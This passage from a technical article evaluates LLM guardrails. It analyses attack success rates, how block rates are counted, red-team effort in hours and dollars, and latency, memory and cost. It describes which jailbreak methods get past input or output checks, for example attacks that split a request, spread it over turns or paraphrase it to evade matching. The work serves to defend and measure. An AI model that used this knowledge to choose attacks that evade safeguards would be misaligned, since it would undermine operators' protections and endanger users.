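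SmoothLLM's increase is much larger. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and returns a response that agrees with the majority of the results. Because it alters what the model reads, it can turn a refusal into compliance, and the equation for the improvement no longer applies. The increase may be larger because the misspellings obscure words that would otherwise have led Llama 3 to refuse, but an average over nine methods can't confirm this.

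GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, did best of the guardrails in the table. It reduced the number of successful attacks by 43%, but more than one in eight attacks still worked.

Llama Guard, placed before the model, had a PGR of 0.704, which means it blocked 296 of every 1,000 attacks, but it lowered the number of successes by only about 10. Of the attacks it let through, 32% succeeded, compared with 24% of all attacks on the unguarded model. Llama Guard was mostly blocking attacks that Llama 3 would have resisted. This is perhaps to be expected, since prompts that are easy for one model to recognize as harmful are often easy for another.

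These differences could change considerably with a different target model. The guardrail would have fewer attacks to prevent if the model refused more of them itself, and more if the model were better at following disguised instructions, as a more capable model might be.

### The same guard before and after the model

With Llama Guard, the ASR is nearly the same whether the guard is placed before the model (0.227) or after it (0.225). The PGR differs much more, at 0.704 before and 0.225 after, so by PGR alone the guard seems about three times better after the model.

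This is probably because the table in *SoK* gives the same value for PGR and ASR for the versions of Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner that run after the model. Taken literally, this would mean that every response these guards let through was harmful. But Llama 3 resisted most of the attacks, so all three guards would have had to block every one of its refusals and other harmless replies. Guards sometimes flag a refusal because of the dangerous prompt that comes with it, but it is hard to believe that all three did so every time.

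The PGR in the table more likely counts different things before and after the model. For an attack to succeed, the output check must return *allow* and the response must be harmful. If the tester records a "pass" only when both conditions hold, the PGR must equal the ASR. Before the model, the PGR seems to count every prompt that gets through, whatever the model then does. This is an inference from the published numbers and definitions. Wang and colleagues have released their code, so anyone who wants to rely on the PGRs for output checks can verify this there first.

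The choice makes a large difference. Suppose Llama Guard passed nine tenths of the responses that weren't harmful. If the PGR counted every response that passed, it would be

0.225 + 0.9 × 0.763 ≈ 0.91,

and Llama Guard would look worse after the model than before it. That would be just as misleading, because an output check is supposed to pass refusals. A more useful figure for an output check is the share of harmful responses it lets through, which is roughly 0.225/0.237, or 95%. To compare the two positions, it is safer to use the ASR and leave out the PGR. Wang and colleagues also include the PGR in their composite ranking, so the problem carries over to that.

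### Who produced the refusal

A tester who runs the guardrail can separate its refusals from the model's at almost no cost. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, did this with guards that read the input and replace a blocked prompt's answer with a fixed sentence. They counted a block only when the response matched that sentence exactly, so a similarly worded refusal by the model didn't count. A language model then judged which of the remaining responses were refusals. The target model never runs on a blocked prompt, so no refusal can fall into both groups. The guardrail's share is

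blocks / (blocks + model refusals).

They applied this to WildGuard, which reads only text, placed in front of two open models that accept text and images, InternVL3-8B and Pixtral-12B. Each test used 100 harmful requests. In one setting, the request appeared in an image, accompanied by harmless placeholder text. The other two settings used text requests that an attack had disguised. WildGuard read the disguised version in one and the original request in the other.

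| What WildGuard read | Guard's blocks | Model's refusals | Guard's share | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The placeholder | 0 | 91 or 36 | 0% | 7% or 59% |
| The disguised request | 28–30 | 34–44 | 41–45% | 25–48% |
| The original request | 98 | about 1 | 99% | 1% |

(Where the first row has two figures, InternVL3's comes first.)

The first two situations can happen in deployment, and the attacker chooses which. The last can happen only in a laboratory, because a real attacker doesn't supply an undisguised copy of the request. A tester has both versions on file and may give the guard the undisguised one by mistake. All three situations would look the same in a typical results table, since authors rarely report what the guard read.

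Zhang and colleagues developed this method after collecting their first data, so they could have chosen an analysis that suited the results. They then registered their predictions and checked them on 20 new combinations of model, guard and input, and the predictions held.

WildGuard didn't distinguish harmful image prompts from harmless ones. It allowed all 300, including 200 harmless prompts, half of them chosen to sound suspicious. GuardReasoner-VL, which can read images, cut the ASR for requests in images from 60% to 2% on Pixtral. But in tests with InternVL3, it also blocked 11 of 100 ordinary harmless image prompts and 81 of 100 difficult harmless ones.

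### A share of refusals is not a share of protection

A guardrail's share of a system's refusals can be 100% even when the guardrail prevents very little harm. When Zhang and colleagues sent 100 undisguised requests as text, WildGuard blocked all of them for both Pixtral and InternVL3. Without WildGuard, Pixtral would have given harmful answers to 45 of the requests and InternVL3 to 5. WildGuard's share was therefore 100% in both systems, but it lowered the ASR by 45 points for Pixtral and only 5 for InternVL3. The unguarded baseline is needed alongside the share to tell which refusals prevented harmful answers.

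For disguised requests, the baseline attack success rate (ASR) ranged from 39% to 60%. WildGuard lowered the ASR by 9 to 20 points when given the disguised text the attacker sent, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. When given the original request instead, it lowered the ASR by 38 to 59 points. Testing WildGuard on the original request would therefore overstate its benefit by a factor of about 2.5 to 6.

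The mistake can inflate a result even when the guardrail gets no better at detecting anything. ECSO is a defence for models that accept images. When a prompt comes with an image, ECSO asks the target model whether its first answer was harmful. If so, the model describes the image in words and answers again without seeing it. Zhang and colleagues attached an unrelated picture to disguised requests, which switched ECSO on. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the attack success rate fell from 68% to 5% when ECSO's internal prompts contained the original request. When they contained the disguised one, it fell by only 3 points, and by 11 points in a later run, but neither of these smaller drops was statistically significant.

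The researchers had predicted that the harm check would account for the inflated result. To test this, they gave the original request to one stage of ECSO at a time, using the two open models. Giving it to the harm check changed the ASR by no more than 4 points in either direction. Giving it to the stage that writes the second answer lowered the ASR by 18 and 26 points for one of the two disguises, but had no significant effect for the other. Where the effect was clear, the ASR fell because the model was answering a prompt with the disguise removed, not because ECSO had become better at recognizing the attack.

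Careful researchers could make this error without noticing. ECSO's published code builds every stage from a single prompt field, so it can't distinguish what the attacker sent from the request recorded in the benchmark. In an audit of other test code, Zhang and colleagues found similar risks but no published result that the problem had inflated. The problem has been demonstrated in one case, and there is no evidence yet that it is widespread.

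Their repeated runs also help in judging small differences in ASR. They ran eighteen combinations on more than one day with the same settings, and the ASR varied by up to 10 points, with a median of 2. Wang and colleagues average over nine attack methods, which should cancel some of this variation, but Llama Guard's one-point improvement still looks too small to rely on.

Using judges to score responses also adds uncertainty. In Zhang and colleagues' data, 259 of 5,000 responses counted as both harmful and refusals, because one judge looked for harm and another for refusal. A response might decline at first and then give some of the information. Subtracting either the attack success rate or the refusal rate from 100% is therefore a poor way to estimate the other.

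### Two checks in a row

When a system checks both the input and the output, testers can assess each check separately. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) describe a guardrail made of two language model agents. One compares prompts with known jailbreaks and summaries of attack strategies, and the other compares responses with answers that earlier jailbreaks produced. The researchers tested the guardrail on three models with fairly weak safety training, so that the models' own refusals would hide less of its effect.

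Their most informative test uses only attacks that draw a harmful response from ChatGLM3-6B, one of the three targets. The input miss rate, m, is the share of these attacks that the input check lets through. The output detection rate, d, is the share of those missed attacks that the output check then catches. Overall detection is

1 − m × (1 − d).

| Guardrail | Input miss rate | Output detection rate | Overall detection |
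|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 56.2% | 3.1% | 45.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 40.8% | 13.7% | 64.8% |
| GuardrailAgent | 13.7% | 15.9% | 88.5% |

For GuardrailAgent, the input check stops 86.3% of the attacks. The output check catches 15.9% of the remaining 13.7%, which adds 2.2 percentage points. Chang and colleagues call this effective secondary protection. That seems generous, although the output check may add more when attacks are new and the input check misses more of them.

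The output detection rate is also easy to misread. A guardrail called AutoDefense, which checks only outputs, caught 47.3% of the harmful responses in the same test. It looks three times as good as GuardrailAgent's output check, but it judged every response, while GuardrailAgent's output check saw only those whose prompts had already fooled the input check. Those cases may well be harder. If AutoDefense took over as the second step and still caught 47.3%, overall detection would rise to

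1 − 0.137 × (1 − 0.473) ≈ 92.8%.

This assumes that a prompt which gets past the first check is no more likely than any other to get past the second. That is doubtful, especially when both checks use the same underlying language model. The only way to find out is to test the two checks together.

The detection rate also depends on which attacks are counted. GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of the full set, which includes attacks that ChatGLM3-6B resists by itself, and 88.5% of the attacks that succeeded against the model. Llama Guard 4's rate fell from 72.0% to 64.8%, while OpenAI Moderation's rose from 39.6% to 45.5%. The successful attacks are the better basis for estimating added protection. If an unguarded model has an ASR of 40% and the guardrail detects 88.5% of the attacks that would succeed, the guarded ASR should be about 40% × 11.5%, or 4.6%.

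### What a fixed set of attacks cannot show

An average attack success rate (ASR) depends on the mix of attacks. GuardrailAgent caught every attack that used certain fixed role-play templates. Against two methods that keep rewriting a prompt in response to the target model's answers, it caught 70% to 91% of attacks, depending on the method and the target. Adding more template attacks to the test would therefore lower the average ASR without any change to the guardrail. A determined attacker can choose the most effective method, so the worst result for any single method is at least as informative as the mean.

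Attackers can also try again. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

GuardReasoner's mean ASR in Wang and colleagues' test was 0.135. With that value as p, an attacker has a 77% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, compared with 93% without the guardrail (p = 0.237). Real attempts aren't independent, because a guard that detects one version of a prompt will often detect the next. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may do better than the formula predicts. A test that uses a prewritten list of prompts measures neither effect.

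GuardrailAgent's input check had about 2,400 stored jailbreak prompts, some of which came from methods that also supplied test prompts. This is similar to the overlap between training and test data in guard models. A guardrail should recognize known attacks, but the results are weaker evidence of protection against unpublished methods.

Chang and colleagues tried to adapt an attack to their guardrail. They automatically paraphrased 1,440 jailbreak prompts and stopped changing each one once it no longer resembled the stored prompts. Of these, 232 got past the comparison with stored prompts, but only 48 got past the whole input check and 20 produced a jailbreak, a success rate of 1.4% compared with 4.9% for the original prompts. The paraphrasing seems to have damaged many of the attacks.

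The result is encouraging, but the simulated attacker was not very capable. It targeted one part of the input check and stopped once it got past that part, whether or not the attack still worked. An attacker who wanted a harmful answer would keep trying until the model gave one.

### Measuring the attacker's effort

Another approach is to measure how long skilled attackers take to break the system. The British government's AI Security Institute does this with universal jailbreaks. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads the institute's red team (the staff who simulate attacks), defines these as attacks that let users carry out harmful processes requiring many exchanges with a model. The attack has to keep producing accurate and harmful information, so a single toxic reply doesn't count.

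The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, for certain kinds of malicious request. UK Tech News' *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable* (2025) reports the change as from minutes to several hours. Davies, probably describing the same comparison, gives times of 10 minutes and 7 hours, a factor of 42. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested, so a pass-or-fail table would give them all the same result and hide an improvement that matters a good deal for deterring casual attackers.

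The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that Davies's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model in about six hours. The drop from the earlier seven hours doesn't show that safeguards had become weaker, because the models differed and the harmful requests may have differed too. The subject of the request alone can greatly change the time needed. In the talk, Davies reports 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content.

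Newer or more capable models aren't necessarily harder to break. Davies found that differences in models' scores on capability benchmarks accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks (R² = 0.097). He attributes improvements in resistance to the engineering effort that developers put into safeguards.

The hours experts need to break a guardrail are harder to standardize than a list of prompts, because they depend on who the experts are, what tools they have and whether they have attacked a similar system before. They also measure only the first attacker's effort. Once someone finds and shares a universal jailbreak, the next person may need only minutes, at least until the developer fixes the weakness.

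Some teams may also run out of time. Suppose five teams each have eight hours, three succeed after 2, 3 and 6 hours, and two fail. The median time to success is 6 hours, however long the other two would have needed, but the mean is unknown. Dropping the two failures would give a mean of 3.7 hours and make the safeguard look weaker than it is.

Measuring protection in money avoids some of the difficulty of comparing experts. The research nonprofit FAR.AI ranks models by the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defines as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or cybersecurity. According to the press release *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (July 2026), testers ran 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 expert-guided ones against each of four models. All the attacks combined publicly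 documented techniques.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | more than $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | more than $14,200 |

The last two costs are lower limits, like the times of the teams that failed. They don't show that the two models are secure, and FAR.AI describes its standard as a floor. A red team free to invent new techniques might still succeed, as the AI Security Institute has with every system it has tested. The results for Grok also show how much the attacker's skill matters. Random assembly produced 63 of the universal jailbreaks against it, and expert guidance produced the other 385 from half as many attacks.

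These hours and dollars apply to whole systems. If a model takes six hours to break, part of that time may be due to its safety training, part to a guardrail and part to other safeguards. A developer could isolate the guardrail's contribution by having comparable teams try to break the same model with and without the guardrail. If the median time were one hour without it and six hours with it, the guardrail would have added about five hours of expert work. Outside testers usually can't run this comparison, because they can't switch off a company's guardrail.

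## Delay, memory and other running costs

A guardrail costs something even when nobody is attacking, because ordinary users wait for its verdicts and its models take up hardware. Wang and colleagues measure both costs by subtraction. If T is the average response time and M is the peak memory in use on the graphics processing unit (GPU), the chip that runs the models, then

extra delay = T(guardrail + model) − T(model)

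GPU memory overhead = M(guardrail + model) − M(model).

If the bank's assistant takes 3.0 seconds to answer without the guardrail and 3.1 seconds with it, the guardrail adds 0.1 seconds of delay. If peak memory rises from 17 to 33 gigabytes, the memory overhead is 16 gigabytes.

### What an average delay hides

A mean can look fine while some users wait much longer than others. Percentiles show this. Half of all requests finish within the median time, 95% within the 95th percentile and 99% within the 99th. Avinash, Pareek and Hada (2025), in *Protect*, report all of these for their company's guardrail, which checks text, images and audio. They timed about 1,000 requests of each kind, from submission to verdict:

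| Input | Mean | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 67 ms | 65 ms | 74 ms | 77 ms |
| Images | 109 ms | 107 ms | 120 ms | 126 ms |
| Audio | 145 ms | 105 ms | 321 ms | 381 ms |

The median audio request is slightly faster than the median image request, but one audio request in twenty takes more than 321 milliseconds. If slow requests occur independently, a customer who sends twenty voice messages has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of waiting that long at least once.

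Measuring high percentiles of delay takes a lot of data, since the 99th percentile of 1,000 requests depends on the ten slowest. Subtracting the 95th percentile without the guardrail from the 95th percentile with it does not give the 95th percentile of the extra delay, because different requests may be slow in the two runs. To get that figure, a tester has to time each request with and without the guardrail, then take the 95th percentile of the differences.

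Total response time is also a poor measure of what people notice in a chat window, where text usually appears as the model writes it. Suppose the first word appears after 0.3 seconds and the last after 3. A check that withholds the response until it is complete, then runs for 0.1 seconds, adds only 0.1 seconds to the total. But it increases the time to first token, during which the user looks at an empty window, from 0.3 seconds to 3.1.

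Delay also depends on load. A guard that needs 50 milliseconds per request and handles one at a time can process 20 requests a second. If 25 arrive every second, the queue grows by five a second, and after a minute a new request has 300 others ahead of it and waits 15 seconds. A test that sends one request at a time would still measure a delay of 50 milliseconds. Real systems often process several requests together in a batch, which raises throughput (the number of requests processed per second) but can slow down each one. A load test therefore has to increase the request rate step by step and record the delay percentiles at each rate.

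### Faster because it blocks

An input check can have a negative extra delay. Let g be the time the guard takes, b the share of requests it blocks and L the model's average generation time. Every request waits for the guard, but only the requests that pass go on to the model, so the average response time is g + (1 − b)L, if we ignore the moment it takes to send a stock refusal. Subtracting L gives

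extra delay = g − bL.

If a guard takes 0.1 seconds per request and blocks 5% of requests, each of which would have taken 3 seconds to generate, the average delay changes by 0.1 − (0.05 × 3) = −0.05 seconds. The average response time falls, but everyone who gets an answer waits 0.1 seconds longer.

The formula assumes that blocked requests would have taken as long to answer as any others. If the target model would have refused them in half a second, the saving shrinks to 0.025 seconds and the extra delay is +0.075 seconds. Whether the guardrail adds or saves time can therefore depend on how long the model's refusals are.

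Wang and colleagues found negligible or even negative extra delays for several input checks when they ran them on jailbreaks, where guards block a large share of prompts. Blocking attacks saves time because the model doesn't have to answer them, but wrongly blocking harmless prompts saves time too. Suppose two guards each take 0.1 seconds to check a prompt, the model takes 3 seconds to answer, and all the prompts are harmless. A guard with a false positive rate (FPR) of 1% adds an average of 0.07 seconds per prompt. A guard with an FPR of 10% reduces the average by 0.2 seconds, so it appears faster even though it wrongly blocks ten times as many prompts.

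This may have affected some published results. Wang and colleagues measured delay for their ranking on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. One version of a guardrail called SelfDefend wrongly blocked 22.1% of those prompts and ranked among the fastest. If a full answer took 3 seconds, these false alarms alone would have cut its mean delay by 0.66 seconds. Most guardrails in the test added no more than about half a second, so an effect of that size could easily change the ranking. The actual effect depends on the generation times.

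Testers should report the delay on harmless requests that the guardrail passed, time the same requests without the guardrail for comparison, and report the FPR alongside the delay.

### Checking while the model works

*SelfDefend* (2024) describes a "shadow" model that checks the prompt while the target model is already processing it, which adds less delay than a check that must finish first. The idea is borrowed from the shadow stack, a protected copy of a program's return addresses that is used to detect tampering.

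The user then waits for whichever is slower. If the model produces its first token after f seconds and the guard gives its verdict after g, the first word can appear at max(f, g), and the extra wait is

max(0, g − f).

If a guard and the model start at the same time and the first token is ready after 0.3 seconds, a guard that takes 0.1 seconds adds no delay, and one that takes 0.8 seconds adds half a second. If the application sends only finished responses and the answer takes 3 seconds to generate, the 0.8-second guard adds no delay either.

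Averages are misleading here too. Suppose the guard takes 0.1 seconds on half the prompts and 0.7 on the other half, while the first token always arrives after 0.4 seconds. On half the prompts, the user waits an extra 0.3 seconds for the guard, which averages to 0.15 seconds across all prompts. Comparing the mean times of the guard and the model would miss this delay, because both are 0.4 seconds.

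With parallel checking, the target model works on every blocked prompt until the verdict arrives, so the operator saves less computation than if the check ran first. Both models must be in memory and running at once, and if they share a GPU, each may slow the other down. An assistant that can transfer money must also hold back any transfer until the guard has finished.

*SelfDefend* claims that the method rarely undermines normal queries. That is hard to reconcile with its 22.1% false positive rate on OR-Bench, although the prompts in OR-Bench sound harmful, unlike most normal queries.

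### The same weights at two speeds

A published latency may not hold on another server. Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026), in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, timed their guard model twice with identical weights. The model has only 0.6 billion parameters and gives its verdict as a single token.

| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark run | 14.30 ms | 28.79 ms | 37.62 ms |
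| Second run, other settings | 32.75 ms | 48.76 ms | 75.95 ms |

In the second run, they switched on the enforce-eager option, which makes the serving software launch GPU operations one by one instead of replaying a recorded sequence. For such a small model, that could explain much of the gap. But they name the GPU only for the second run, so different hardware could also have contributed.

In the main run, HiveTraceGuard-Pro had the lowest median latency of fifteen guards, 0.41 milliseconds below that of Shieldstral, a model with five times as many parameters. That difference means very little, because a change of settings can add 18 milliseconds. Oblakov and colleagues say that the absolute values aren't portable and that only ratios within one run are comparable.

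Even the ratios don't travel well. Several guards appear in more than one of these papers, including Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*:

| Guard | Oblakov and colleagues, median | Liu and colleagues, average | Avinash and colleagues, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 63 ms | 29 ms | |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 86 ms | 62 ms | 28 ms |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 153 ms | 64 ms | |
| WildGuard 7B | | 74 ms | 22 ms |

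Qwen3Guard took 1.8 times as long as Llama Guard 4 in one test and about the same time in another.

Avinash and colleagues stopped every guard after two output tokens, which at least partly explains the low values in the last column. In the test by Liu and colleagues, WildGuard wrote about 21 tokens per verdict, so a limit of two would cut it off near the start. Protect's median time was 26 milliseconds under the two-token limit and 65 milliseconds for a complete verdict on text.

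Output length also helps explain why a model's size doesn't reliably predict its speed. In the run by Oblakov and colleagues, a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard took 20.5 milliseconds, while a 0.6-billion-parameter version of Qwen3Guard took 37.2.

### The price of reasoning

A guard that writes out its reasoning needs another pass through the model for every token it writes. GuardReasoner's 8B version writes about 269 tokens of reasoning per request. Liu and colleagues started from GuardReasoner's weights and trained REALGUARD to reason without text. At each step, REALGUARD feeds its internal state back in as the next input instead of choosing a word. It then computes the probability that it has finished reasoning, and stops when that probability exceeds 0.7 or after six steps. The 8B version needs 1.6 steps on average.

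| Guard (8B) | Time per input | F1, harmful requests | F1, average of three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner | 792 ms | 80.98 | 83.95 |
| REALGUARD | 56.83 ms | 82.82 | 84.91 |
| GuardReasoner retrained on labels only | 67.70 ms | 81.56 | 82.95 |
| Qwen3Guard, lenient setting | 63.60 ms | 83.72 | 84.50 |

(The three tasks are detecting harmful requests, refusals and harmful responses.)

REALGUARD is about 14 times as fast as GuardReasoner and slightly more accurate. Most of the speed comes from not writing out the reasoning, since the version that gives only labels is also fast. That version skips the reasoning steps but took 11 milliseconds longer than REALGUARD, which suggests that differences this small are weak evidence about the methods.

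The reasoning's contribution to accuracy is less clear. On harmful requests, the label-only version scored slightly higher than GuardReasoner, and Qwen3Guard beat both without any reasoning, though it scored only 76.46 with its stricter setting. The label-only version did worse mainly at detecting refusals. On a separate set of adversarial prompts, GuardReasoner did a little better than REALGUARD, with an F1 of 93.64 against 92.60. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, GuardReasoner let the fewest attacks succeed, but its input check was among the slowest. A deployer that mainly fears skilled attackers might reasonably use the reasoning, but these results don't strongly support running it on every request.

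Liu and colleagues define latency as time "per input at batch size 8". GuardReasoner's 792 milliseconds would mean 2.8 milliseconds per output token, which is very fast for a model of this size, so the reported figures may be the time for a whole batch divided by eight. In that case, a user would wait about 0.45 seconds for REALGUARD and more than 6 seconds for GuardReasoner, though the ratio would stay the same. The latencies for GuardReasoner, WildGuard and Llama Guard are all whole numbers of milliseconds, while most of the others have decimals, so those three may come from a separate run. Only an enormous difference in settings could produce a factor of 14, but the exact factor is uncertain.

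A separate small model can still explain REALGUARD's verdicts on request. Each explanation takes another 245 milliseconds for the 8B guard. If auditors ask about one verdict in a hundred, that adds about 2.5 milliseconds to the average time per verdict.

Protect writes its verdict before its explanation. The system acts as soon as the verdict is complete, and the explanation goes to a log or to the user when it is ready. For text, the median time is 65 milliseconds to the verdict and 653 milliseconds to the end of the explanation. The user waits for only about a tenth of the full time, but the guard's hardware is busy for all of it, which matters once requests start to queue.

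An explanation written after the verdict can't improve the verdict. In Protect's case this may be no great loss. Avinash and colleagues also trained a version that reasons before deciding, and on text it was worse than the label-only version at detecting violations in all four of their categories. (Whether explanations of either kind are any good is a matter of transparency.)

### Memory

A model's weights usually take up most of the memory. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, a guard with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes for its weights alone.

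LLM-based guardrails therefore generally use the most memory, and Wang and colleagues found that GuardReasoner used the most of all. Memory use in the other families is less predictable. SmoothLLM, which they count as rule-based here, added no memory. Among the model-based guardrails, Prompt Guard and GradientCuff added almost none, but GradSafe used more than several of the LLM-based ones. GradSafe computes gradients, which show how a change in each weight would affect the output, and this requires storing many intermediate results.

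A guardrail with zero memory overhead can still use a lot of computing time. SmoothLLM needs no extra model because it runs the target model several times for each prompt. GradientCuff also relies on the target model, and it had one of the longest delays in the test.

Memory also depends on the length of the input and on the code. Oblakov and colleagues break it down for HiveTraceGuard-Pro, whose weights take 1.11 GiB (a GiB is about 1.07 gigabytes):

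| Input length | Peak, default code | Peak, last position only |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 1.92 GiB | 1.39 GiB |
| 8,192 tokens | 4.33 GiB | 2.20 GiB |

By default, the software computes a score for each of the 151,936 tokens in the vocabulary at every position in the input. A guard that answers with one token needs those scores only at the last position. Computing scores only there halves peak memory use for long inputs and doesn't change the verdicts.

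Memory figures depend on the method of measurement too. The 1.92 GiB counts only memory that the model's own computations used, while the whole process took 2.51 GiB. Some serving software also reserves a fixed share of the GPU's memory in advance. In their second speed test, the researchers set this share to 35% of an 80-gigabyte card, or 28 gigabytes. Subtracting peak memory readings in that set-up would measure the reservation, and would make a very small guard appear to need more memory than an 8B one.

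### Extra calls and tokens

When an operator rents models through a provider's API, the provider handles memory and the operator's bill depends on calls and tokens. The evaluation tool in NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails library counts both, with separate totals for input and output tokens. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* demonstrates the tool on a company chatbot that runs on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The test set has 215 interactions, and NVIDIA added its own guardrails one step at a time.

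| Guardrails | Mean latency | 95th percentile | Tokens per second | Violations detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.91 s | 0.97 s | 112.9 | 75.0% |
| Content safety (input and output) | 1.29 s | 1.38 s | 101.2 | 83.0% |
| + jailbreak detection | 1.36 s | 1.45 s | 99.0 | 89.1% |
| + topic control | 1.44 s | 1.66 s | 98.7 | 98.9% |

NVIDIA concludes that the first layer adds the most delay and that later ones add little. But the first layer, content safety, runs two checks, one of which must wait for the finished response, while each later step adds a single input check. Content safety might appear to add just as much delay if it came last. The final step also raises the 95th percentile of latency by 0.21 seconds, more than twice the rise in the mean, although with 215 interactions this depends on about eleven slow ones. The test set contains policy violations, so refusals, which are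 shorter than answers, may hide some of the delay.

With all guardrails on, mean latency rises by 58%, but the number of tokens per second falls by only 13%. Multiplying tokens per second by mean latency gives roughly 103 tokens per interaction without guardrails and 142 with all of them, so the count probably includes tokens written by the guard models, which users never see. The tokens-per-second figure is also measured per interaction, so it doesn't show how many users the system can serve at once.

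### Money per request

None of these papers gives a price per request, but it is easy to work out from the tokens. Suppose the bank rents a guard model at $0.20 per million tokens. Each check has to read the bank's safety policy, which is 1,000 tokens long. The input check reads the policy and a message of 200 tokens, and the output check reads the policy, the message and a response of 400 tokens. Together that is 2,800 tokens, or $0.00056 per request and $560 per million requests. More than two thirds of this pays for reading the policy twice, so shortening the policy would save more than anything else. (Some providers charge less for text that they have recently processed, which would have a similar effect.)

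If the bank runs the guard on its own GPU, the cost per request depends mostly on how busy the GPU is. At $2 an hour, the GPU costs $48 a day, or about $0.00005 per request with a million requests a day and $0.005 with 10,000.

When an input check blocks a request, it saves the cost of an answer as well as the time. If an answer costs $0.005 and the guard blocks 5% of requests, it saves an average of $0.00025 per request. Wrong blocks add to this saving too, so a cost comparison should include the FPR, just as a speed test should.

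All of these sums are small compared with the cost of staff time. Spending one minute on each of the 10,890 requests blocked in the earlier example would take staff more than 180 hours. A guard model that costs twice as much but halves the false alarms would probably pay for itself.

### Reporting a latency that others can reproduce

Most published latencies lack some of the information needed to repeat them. Liu and colleagues give the batch size but not the GPU, and Wang and colleagues give the GPU but measure delay against the response time of one particular target model. To be reproducible, a latency figure should come with:

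- the model and number of GPUs, and whether the guard shares them with the target model
- the serving software, its version and options, and the number format of the weights
- how many requests ran at once, and whether the time is for a whole batch or divided by its size
- the lengths of the inputs, including any policy text, and the limit on output tokens
- where the clock started and stopped, such as at the user's end or inside the server, and at the first token, the verdict or the end of the explanation
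- whether the tester discarded the first requests, which are often slower while the software warms up
- the number of requests, with the median and the 95th and 99th percentiles as well as the mean
- the share of requests that the guardrail blocked, and a separate figure for harmless requests that passed
- for extra delay, the target model and how long it takes to respond without the guardrail.

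## Intervention stage: a category with measurable effects

Two guardrails that take equally long to run can delay users by different amounts if one runs before the model and the other after it. The stage at which a guardrail runs also determines what it can read and what it can still prevent.

### What each stage can read

A pre-processing guardrail reads only the request, so it has to predict what the model would write, and attackers can exploit that. DrAttack, one of the attacks Wang and colleagues tested, splits a harmful request into pieces that look innocent. The bank user's theatre scene is also difficult, because the same request could produce either a vague comic sketch or a usable fraud script.

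Intra-processing guardrails use numbers that the target model computes while it handles the prompt. Some guardrails use gradients. GradSafe pairs the prompt with a compliant reply, computes the gradients and compares them with the pattern that known unsafe prompts produce. GradientCuff measures how sharply the model's tendency to refuse changes when the prompt changes slightly. Other guardrails use hidden states, the model's internal representation of the text so far. Circuit Breaking, for example, interrupts the model when its hidden state looks harmful.

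A post-processing guardrail evaluates the response, often together with the request. It doesn't have to predict what the model will write, but the operator has already paid to generate the response.

These differences affect which attacks get through. Wang and colleagues ran WildGuard and GuardReasoner both before and after Llama 3, and these are some of the attack success rates:

| Attack (number of prompts) | No guardrail | WildGuard, before / after | GuardReasoner, before / after |
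|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks collected online (1,000) | 7.8% | 0.4% / 2.0% | 0.0% / 2.3% |
| LLM-Fuzzer (100) | 49% | 0% / 9% | 1% / 5% |
| DrAttack (100) | 10% | 8% / 6% | 8% / 3% |
| ActorAttack (600) | 22.7% | 15.0% / 14.8% | 14.3% / 10.7% |

The first two attacks rely on jailbreak templates written by people, which LLM-Fuzzer rewrites automatically. An input check can recognize the template, and both guards did better when placed before the model. GuardReasoner did better after the model against DrAttack, which hides the request, and ActorAttack, which spreads it over several messages. The DrAttack result rests on a difference of five individual attacks, so it could be chance, but the overall pattern is what one would expect given the text each check receives. The pattern is not visible in GuardReasoner's averages over all nine attacks, which are 13.5% before the model and 14.1% after.

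### Stage and delay

The stages occur in order, but the time between them varies. If the model writes 50 tokens a second, an output check starts 0.4 seconds after generation begins for a 20-token reply and 20 seconds after for a 1,000-token reply. The label "post-processing" is correct in both cases but doesn't indicate which delay the user experienced.

Wang and colleagues tested three guards both before and after the model, so that only the stage changed. They convert the extra delays to scores between 0 and 1, where the fastest guardrail in the test gets 1 and the slowest gets 0:

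| Guard | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| WildGuard | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| GuardReasoner | 0.18 | 0.00 |

All three add more delay after the model than before it. But moving a guard costs at most 18% of the range between the fastest and slowest guardrails, whereas replacing Llama Guard with GuardReasoner as the input check costs 82%. (In their text, Wang and colleagues name GuardReasoner's input check as the slowest, although the scores put its output check last.)

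The other comparisons between stages also change the guard. GradSafe and GradientCuff are both intra-processing guardrails, but GradSafe scores 0.87 and GradientCuff 0.24. Neither has a version that runs at another stage, so the test can't show whether intra-processing itself is fast or slow.

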